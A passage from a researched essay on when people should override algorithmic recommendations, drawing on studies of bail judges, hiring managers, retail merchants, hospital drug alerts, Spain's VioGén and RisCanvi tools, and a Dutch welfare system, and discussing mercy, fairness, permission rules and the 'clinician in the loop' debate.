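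Weighing errors by the harm they cause can reverse the conclusion drawn from the table. If the caseworker overrides 100 denials, 70 of which were correct, accuracy falls to 81%. But she prevents 30 wrong denials, which would have caused 120 units of harm, and makes 70 wrong grants, which cause 70 units.

Still, if overriding denials as a class leads to better decisions, the agency should change the threshold instead of waiting for caseworkers to overturn denials one at a time. A manager who took these costs into account would set the software to recommend a denial only when the denial was at least 80% likely to be right. A caseworker would then need to know something about the particular claimant to justify an override.

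### What would the jailed defendant have done?

To apply the condition to real decisions, a researcher must know who was right in the overridden cases, and often nobody can find out. If a judge rejects a recommendation to release a defendant and keeps him in jail, no record will show whether the defendant would have missed his court date or committed a crime in the city. If the judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a robbery, everyone can see the mistake.

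Outcomes are similarly missing when a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects an applicant. Comparing only the cases with known outcomes can give the wrong answer, because the judge did not choose at random whom to release. Because of the missing outcomes, a judge who jails too many people also gets little evidence that she is doing so.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided the problem in a study of 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, they were supposed to consider only these two risks.

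Their method works roughly as follows.

1. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened had she released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who departs from the recommendations only because she is more lenient will do exactly as well as the algorithm on this test. She does better or worse only if she ranks defendants differently.
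2. The judges jailed some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so the misconduct rate for the algorithm's 80% is unknown.
3. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so that judges on the same shift see similar defendants on average. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved.
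4. They repeat the estimate for a range of scores, and so obtain a figure for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

Without the near-random assignment, the data could only have placed the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%, allowing for the possibility that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, or that every one would have behaved badly.

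Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the release rates the judges had chosen, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

Another comparison is consistent with that last figure, which seems hard to believe. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants were lower-risk on average than the released ones. The difference is small, however, and the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point.

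The judges might look unskilled only because they had different priorities, such as preventing violence. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent offences, and again weighting each offence by its cost to society. The results were similar, and on the weighted measure 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. The standard error on that share is six percentage points, so the share alone is not firm evidence that any judge beats the algorithm. But judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, which luck would not explain.

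The better and weaker judges rejected recommendations at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have told the two groups apart by their override rates. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not distinguish them either. The only characteristic that did was a police background, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

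The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the court data, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating circumstances that court staff had noted.

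The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The earlier case was vivid but contained no information about the next defendant, which is close to what Dawes, Faust and Meehl had in mind.

Courts can't reliably identify the good judges and let only them override the algorithm, because estimates of each judge's performance are too noisy, even with hundreds of cases per judge. Caseworkers would be even harder to grade if their agency never learned what happened to most of their claimants. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the algorithm omits, which doesn't require ranking the judges.

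More public scrutiny doesn't seem to lead to better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Managers, merchants and forecasters

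Bail might be unusual, since these judges generally made up their minds from a short report. Studies of business decisions are more mixed.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant over an available green one. The firms wanted workers who would stay, but managers who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner than those hired by managers who made fewer, even when both had similar applicants to choose from.

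This evidence compares managers rather than individual overrides. A manager who made many exceptions might also be bad at hiring in other ways, and the firms could not see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some of the green applicants managers passed over were hired later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants managers had chosen over them.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes how a car parts retailer avoided the missing-outcome problem by running an experiment. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from stores, and its merchants could choose to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest. The same product could therefore be removed from one store and kept in another.

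The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that a new product's short sales history gives the software little data, while a merchant may know that the cars the product fits have just started to need repairs. An old product has a long sales history, and a merchant who keeps it may be reluctant to give up on it.

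A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested letting merchants change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products but only 24 merchants.

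The two experiments differed in more than one way, so they can't establish that changing an input is better than overriding an output, but it is a reasonable guess. A merchant who knows that demand is about to rise can enter that fact and let the software calculate how many parts each store needs. A merchant who overrides the final answer has to work out the quantities as well. In the benefits office, the caseworker could remove the other man's tax record and have the software score the claim again, instead of trying to judge how much of the 82 to disregard.

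Forecasters who adjust a system's sales predictions also have a mixed record. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the change was large. Optimism may explain some of the harmful increases. A large cut is more likely to have a definite reason that the system hasn't taken into account, such as the loss of a customer.

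Kesavan and colleagues had data on both forecasts and profits, and found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily increase profit. For example, a more accurate forecast for a part that every store already stocks in quantity does not affect profit.

Evidence from medicine points both ways. According to Angelova and colleagues, one study of patients with an irregular heartbeat found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines rather than software, but the question of when an expert should depart from the advice is the same.

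### When the software itself breaks

The bail algorithm worked as its designers intended. It made mistakes because people's behaviour is hard to predict, and a judge faces the same difficulty. A software fault may produce a different kind of mistake, which a person reading the file can recognise.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a fault in a risk-scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Software gives the screener a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical glitch fed the software wrong information, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low.

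The researchers calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the glitch, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

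The study doesn't establish that children were safer as a result, because it compares the screeners with a corrected score, which could be wrong about a family. But it gives a reason for keeping people who can override the software, even where the software usually predicts better than they do. The man with the wrong tax record was also harmed by a fault rather than by a difficult prediction.

A person can catch such faults more easily if the software flags doubtful cases. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an operator when a claimant's income records conflict with what he declared. It warns that even a highly uncertain case may not be referred to a person unless the designers have programmed the system to do so.

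### Are people and software better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed signs of a gain.

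The result also depended on whether people or the software performed better alone. When people did, combining the two produced better results than either alone, but when the software did, adding people made the results worse. This fits the override condition, because someone who is better at a task than the software is also more likely to recognise its mistakes, while someone who is worse at it has trouble telling a mistake from an unexpected correct answer.

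The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many resemble the hotel-review task, in which people had no information that the software lacked. Participants therefore had few chances to correct the system using an important fact missing from its data. This makes the experiments better evidence about people who second-guess a system from the same information than about a caseworker who can telephone the claimant to learn more.

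Chatbots have produced similar results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors using their usual reference works without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested three language models and 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them.

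Those participants were not professionals, and part of the problem was that they left out details when describing the scenario. Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are considerably stronger. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a person to correct, so she must choose her overrides more carefully, but the model still can't take the leg into account unless somebody mentions it.

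### Mercy, fairness and a hearing

An override can also have a purpose other than accuracy. Suppose the claimant did fail to report a week's earnings, but he spent the money on his mother's funeral. The score is right, and the rules require the agency to suspend his payments. A caseworker who pays him anyway makes the agency's decisions less accurate, if accuracy means detecting people who broke the rules.

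Whether a judge may override a risk score out of mercy depends on the purpose of the decision. The law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so releasing a dangerous man out of pity would have been a bad decision. Judges passing sentence have wider aims. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia and found that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises the predicted risk, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because the young seem less culpable. If a study measured only reoffending, this leniency would be counted as a mistake.

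Mercy can justify treating someone better than the system recommends, but not worse. A caseworker who suspends a claimant the software had cleared can defend that decision only if she is right about him. Mercy can also harm others, at least in bail cases, where a released defendant may commit a new crime against people who had no say in the judge's leniency.

Fairness is a stronger reason to override the software when its mistakes affect one group more than others. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if Allegheny County had followed its child-welfare software alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The call screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

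But discretion can also widen racial disparities. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness does not explain the weaker judges' results.

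Overriding the system out of mercy can be unfair to others. If the man who paid for a funeral keeps his benefit because his caseworker was sympathetic, another man in the same position may lose his only because he was assigned a different caseworker. If the reason for an override is good, the agency should probably write it into the rules so that everyone can rely on it. Rules cannot foresee every such case, but if caseworkers recorded their reason for each merciful override, the agency could at least notice when the same reason recurs.

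The claimant may also feel entitled to explain himself to someone who will listen and could change the decision. He might accept a refusal from a caseworker that he would resent from a machine. This claim to a hearing justifies giving the caseworker the power to override and enough time to hear him, but it doesn't justify any particular override. If she considers what he says and still thinks the suspension is right, she has given him the hearing he wanted.

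An agency that abolished overrides because they lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% would avoid 40 wrong decisions in every 1,000, but claimants would be left talking to staff who could not change the decision. It might do better to keep the power and use it less often, perhaps by moving it to an appeal where someone has an hour instead of six minutes. Keeping the power does not guarantee that anyone listens to the person affected. The bail judges could override the algorithm for any reason, but they generally decided before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him no questions.

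## How do professionals use the power to override in practice?

The bail judges could reject any recommendation, and they did so often enough to increase misconduct by defendants. Hospital doctors override most of the warnings they see, while people in some other jobs hardly ever use the same formal power. Published override rates range from under 1% to over 95%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what the software does and what researchers count.

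### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software compares it with the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning, for example that two drugs interact or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts with data from 2000 to 2017. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across studies.

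Later figures are similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, although all of them concerned "very severe" interactions. About half of those alerts were for prescribing two kinds of blood thinner together. Many alerts were false alarms, because the software checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period and did not account for patient data such as heart measurements.

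In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A study by Nanji and colleagues of American outpatient practices between 2009 and 2011 gives the most instructive figures, because it covers several types of alert at the same sites.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
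|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode the first three types of alert at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell which type to worry about.

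The last column depends on the reviewers' standards as well as the doctors' decisions. In one study of intensive care in 2016, reviewers found none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. In another, which began the same year, they approved 82%. Reviewers working on the same study generally agreed with each other closely, so the difference probably lies in the criteria each team wrote, or in the alerts themselves. (Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.)

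Even doctors who frequently override alerts can often justify doing so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care between 2009 and 2011. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

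"Override" is also a misleading word for some of what the doctors did. In Medina, the most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). These doctors kept the prescription but said they would act on the warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, users put the decision off, and the reason they chose was that they would measure the pressure again, look at the chart or talk to the patient.

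Doctors override less when an alert is rarer and more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024, prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Overrides were tied much more closely to the patient's history than to the specialty. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients with a record of earlier use of such a painkiller, compared with 37 of 949 (about 4%) for patients without one.

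### Police, prisons, job centres and courts

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection she gets. The officer may change the level. Officials said the police accept the software's level about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star.

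The 95% figure dates back to at least 2014. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, also gives it and cites a publication from that year. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) still gives the same figure, which may mean that officers' habits have been very stable or that nobody has counted again. Either way, it describes the old version of the system. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from Spain's interior ministry, introduced a new version from 30 June 2025, after more than 7.1 million risk assessments. The new software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk.

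*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) covers RisCanvi, among other tools. Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways. Prison professionals can change the result, and in 2021 the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that they did so in about 3% of cases.

Advisers in Poland's job centres overrode the system even less often, changing a jobseeker's category in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The advisers were overworked, and local managers sometimes forbade them to make such changes.

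American judges follow system advice much less often. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score before deciding on bail, and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail if judges had followed that default, but only 29% were. Judges therefore overrode at least two in three of the recommendations for release. They released somewhat more people just after the law changed, then drifted back towards their old habits.

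| System | Who could override | Period | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drug-interaction alerts, teaching hospital | Prescribers | 2019–2021 | 88.2% of alerts |
| Genetic alerts for painkillers | Prescribers | 2020–2024 | 37% of alerts |
| Kentucky bail scores | Judges | After the 2011 law | At least two-thirds of recommendations for release |
| VioGén | Police officers | Figure published by 2014, repeated in 2025 | About 5% of scores |
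| RisCanvi | Prison professionals | Reported in 2021 | About 3% of results |
| Polish jobseeker profiles | Job-centre advisers | Reported in 2015 | Under 1% of profiles |

The table's override rates for doctors and police officers are not directly comparable, so doctors' much higher rate does not mean that they are twenty times as independent. A drug alert appears only when the software detects a possible problem, whereas VioGén scores every woman. If 5 in every 100 prescriptions set off an alert and doctors override 90% of those alerts, they override the software on 4.5% of all prescriptions, about the same rate as the Spanish police.

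Lenders count overrides separately by direction. Approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off is a low-side override, and refusing one who scored above it is a high-side override. Suppose 600 applicants score above the cut-off and 400 below. If staff refuse 60 of the first group and approve 20 of the second, the high-side rate is 10% and the low-side rate is 5%. The combined rate of 8% would not show that most of the overrides were refusals. Lenders seldom publish these rates, but American bank regulators have expected banks to monitor overrides since the 1990s, partly because an unexplained refusal above the cut-off may conceal discrimination.

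### Why the rate alone proves little

A high override rate can mean that people are careless or that the advice is bad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how bad advice can make people careless, because after enough false alarms clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit, including the true ones. Sometimes the alert is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) found one, meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital, that also appeared when staff at an outpatient clinic opened the record, though they could not sensibly have followed it.

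*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) compared hospitals whose pumps warn nurses about unusual doses. Even where staff used the pumps' safety software equally often, alert and override rates were very different, apparently because each hospital had configured the limits differently.

Low override rates are just as ambiguous. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. This doesn't show that officers should have raised those scores. About 85% of women with active cases in late 2024 were in the lower categories. The share among the women killed was 56%, which suggests that the scores had some predictive value, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different years. We would need to know how many of the 55 files contained a warning sign that an attentive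 officer could have acted on to judge whether the officers deferred too much.

Two separate figures would be more useful than the override rate: the share of wrong advice that people reject and the share of right advice that they reject. Oversight is working to the extent that the first is higher than the second. The painkiller alerts come closest to providing these figures, because prescribers clearly treated patients with and without earlier use differently. The rates are not enough to determine whether earlier use was a good enough reason, because that is a medical question.

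### Reasons required only for departures

Institutions can make overriding harder without forbidding it. The most common way is to ask only those who disagree with the software for an explanation. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. She can accept the flag and order a biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

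A trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) gives some idea of how much behaviour can change when professionals must give reasons for only one of their options. In some of the 47 American primary-care practices studied, doctors had to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics do not cure. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5%. It also fell in the comparison practices, from 24% to 13%, so the requirement seems to account for about seven percentage points of the drop.

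The researchers in that study wanted to discourage a choice that was nearly always wrong. But an agency that asks for reasons only from caseworkers who override the fraud score puts the same pressure on good overrides as on bad ones.

The reasons recorded for overrides may not be very informative. A kidney-disease alert made users who overrode it choose a reason from a short list, which had no option for thinking the recommendation was wrong. Users who thought so had to choose "other" or a reason that was not quite true. Some gave their real reasons in the comment box, such as that they disagreed with the advice or that the patient could not tolerate the drug.

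### Asking permission

Needing someone else's approval to override is a heavier burden. Senator Ed Markey told a US Senate hearing that he had heard from nurses who could not override clinical software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away", and from health workers whose employers had punished them for disagreeing with an algorithm. The news site MeriTalk reported his remarks when he introduced a bill on the subject. Because they are a politician's secondhand account, they are evidence that this happens but not of how often.

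In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023, 24% said that an algorithm had prompted them to do something they thought was not in the patient's interest. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. These percentages call for some caution because the union campaigns against these systems and its members may have stronger views than other nurses.

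The same newspaper reported that an alert flagged sepsis in a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. She was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white-cell count just as an infection does. She could override the alert if a doctor agreed, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be mistaken. She followed the protocol and drew blood. Beebe knew about the leukaemia, which was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, but she could not act on it alone.

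A trial by Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) at two Philadelphia hospitals found that permission rules prevent some bad overrides. The software all but blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens it. Doctors with a good reason to prescribe both usually had to contact the pharmacy. They gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the group without them. But four patients had to wait for treatment they needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

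Requiring permission to override a system is easier to defend when overrides are rare and someone nearby can approve them quickly, even at night. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides and still rejected many faulty scores.

### Time targets

Targets discourage overrides even if no rule mentions overrides. Suppose the caseworker must close sixty files a day at six minutes each, and an override takes her twenty minutes because she has to telephone the claimant and write up what he says. If she makes five overrides, she finishes the day at least ten files short, and her manager notices the shortfall before he notices that five claimants kept their rent money.

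There is little direct evidence on how workload affects professionals' use of overrides. Eticas cites a 2020 publication by Estévez Mendoza, which reports that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the pandemic increased their workload. This is consistent with the experiment in which people used advice less well under a time limit, but much else changed for the police in 2020. Eticas says it has no data on how workload affects the women's protection.

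### Officers who may raise the risk but not lower it

Spanish police officers could raise VioGén's risk score but could not lower it, according to Eticas and to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Officers changed roughly 5% of scores, and if that rule was in force when the changes were counted, all of them must have been increases.

There are good reasons for the rule. If the police wrongly classify a woman as low-risk, she may die, whereas wrongly classifying her as high-risk wastes patrols. An officer may also be tempted to lower a score because he finds the woman unconvincing or has no one to send, and the rule prevents him from doing so.

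Police protection is limited, and the designers of an earlier version of the questionnaire set its thresholds partly according to the resources available. If many officers raise scores and none can lower them, some patrols will go to women who need them less than others do. An officer who knows that a high score rests on a misunderstanding cannot fix it unless he can correct the answer that produced it.

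Raising a score also has a drawback. VioGén automatically assigns police protection measures according to the level, so an officer who raises it creates work for his colleagues. This might help explain why officers seldom do so, although nobody seems to have asked them in a way that would settle the question.

The override rate also means something different when officers can change scores in only one direction. If they can only raise scores, an officer who thinks a third of the scores are too high and none too low will have an override rate of zero, the same as an officer who never thinks about the scores.

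### Checking only the departures

At the teaching hospital with the severe interaction alerts, pharmacists reviewed prescribers' overrides. They recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about 25 in every 1,000 reviewed overrides led to a change. Having a second expert review overrides is sensible because a missed interaction can be fatal.

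Reviewing only overrides works badly for a fraud score. If quality-control staff check the claims a caseworker pays against advice, but never those she suspends in line with it, she has one more reason to follow the advice even when it is wrong. Because these audits can find only claims that were wrongly paid, the agency will also conclude that its caseworkers are too lenient.

### The Dutch welfare office

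Several of these pressures appear together in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers there use software called Avola to help them decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers derived from the law and legal experts checked, and it makes no predictions. The city's public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker takes the final decision.

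One participant, a legal adviser at a civil-society organisation, pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may have had too little time to disagree with Avola, or they may have had to justify each disagreement in writing while quality-assurance staff checked whether it was warranted.

This is a conjecture. The study had eight participants, none of them caseworkers: four municipal staff who worked on algorithm governance or managed the product, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil-society groups. The suggestion that caseworkers might trust Avola too much because it "implements the law" also comes from a hypothetical accident, which the researchers constructed using a method from safety engineering. In the same scenario, an out-of-date record leads Avola to the wrong answer and the caseworker fails to notice.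 The researchers did not observe this happening, and they report no override rate.

The city's own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights stated that nobody tracked error metrics. When asked how often the system went wrong, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers also found that complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have been the person the citizen was complaining about. They suggest that nobody may have looked for patterns across the complaints.

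The problem they documented is arguably worse than the one they imagined. If a city doesn't count its software's errors, it cannot know whether its caseworkers agree with the software because it is right or for some other reason.

### Asking for reasons both ways, and deciding first

If caseworkers had to give a reason whether they accepted or overrode the system's advice, disagreeing would take no more work than agreeing, but the evidence that this would also improve decisions is indirect. In 1997 Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that people who wrote out their reasons before choosing were less swayed by how a problem was worded. But Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that students who analysed why they liked various jams gave ratings further from those of experts than students who only tasted them. Giving reasons probably helps most when a decision should rest on facts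 that a person can state, as a benefits decision should. Even then, a caseworker could paste a stock reason such as "score consistent with file" into every record.

A second design has the person record a decision before seeing the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, a delay before the advice and a button to request it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants liked them less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

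Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the idea of deciding first with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the software's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. This fits the research on people who have already committed to a position. Deciding first protects independent judgment, but it can also make people stubborn, which could lead to worse decisions when the tool is usually better than its users.

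The caseworker in the benefits office would also need time to read the whole file before seeing the score, and an agency that allows six minutes per case has in effect decided not to provide it.

### Planted errors, fairer reviews and feedback

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag and notifies staff afterwards. The practice addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured in 2005. Volunteers searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short sessions with many targets and full feedback made people more alert for a while.

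A caseworker whose software is right 97% of the time rarely finds a mistake, so she gradually stops expecting any. An agency could plant errors in her cases, both to test her and to give her some to find. It would have to make sure that a planted error never stops a real payment. The errors should also resemble those the software makes, because a caseworker who catches a misspelt name may still miss a tax record that belongs to someone else.

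To review both a caseworker's overrides and her agreements, a reviewer would do better to read ten of each, without knowing which are which, than to read 20 files drawn at random. If the caseworker overrides 5% of recommendations, a random sample of 20 will contain one override on average and often none. This advice rests more on the logic of sampling than on trials, but following it takes no more work than reviewing 20 overrides.

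The evidence for feedback is better. In Meeker's trial, another group of doctors received monthly emails comparing their antibiotic prescribing with that of the best performers. Their inappropriate prescribing fell from 20% to 4%, around five percentage points more than in the comparison practices. These emails relied on a clear standard of what was inappropriate. If an agency told its caseworkers only how often their colleagues override the software, the caseworkers might just move towards the average. They need to learn how individual decisions turned out, including which suspensions a tribunal reversed.

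The people who run the software also need feedback. When doctors override nine out of ten severe alerts, and one pair of blood thinners causes half of them, rewriting that alert may do more good than training doctors to be more vigilant.

### The case against the clinician in the loop

In 2026 two publications went further and questioned whether medicine should rely on overrides for safety at all. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that the "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. This recommendation assumes that clinicians already at the limit of their time and attention can both look after patients and reliably catch errors in complicated software.

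They also object to treating medical AI as one thing. A hospital may have built its own risk score for the emergency department, which no regulator has examined. Software that reads scans usually counts as a medical device, and regulators check it. A general practitioner may use a chatbot that was never designed for medicine. The same doctor is supposed to be the safeguard for all three, although these tools need different kinds of governance and she knows least about the ones nobody else has tested.

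*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. Nicholson Price, who also co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, says there is growing evidence that doctors and other providers are poorly prepared for this burden. He suggests that the drug regulator or national accreditation laboratories could do some of the checking centrally, while each hospital would have to establish that a product works in its own environment. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering, similarly asked at the hearing where Markey introduced his bill that every healthcare organisation have a process for vetting AI software.

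Under both proposals, a doctor still has to notice that a particular patient has leukaemia, because no central laboratory can do that. Price thinks the difficulty is writing performance standards that allow for how much people and situations vary. One way would be to test a tool with ordinary users at the end of a long shift, and approve it only if it is safe given how often they catch its mistakes. If a thyroid tool is safe only when specialists reject four out of five of its false alarms, and in trials they reject one in five, the manufacturer would have to improve the tool.

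## What does the law require of the named person, and who has a legal right to override?

Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who thought a sepsis alert was wrong, needed a doctor's agreement to override it and expected to be disciplined if she was mistaken. Few laws would have helped her. Many laws require an institution to put a person in charge of a decision, and some require it to give that person authority to reject the software's advice, but hardly any stop an employer from punishing the person for using that authority.

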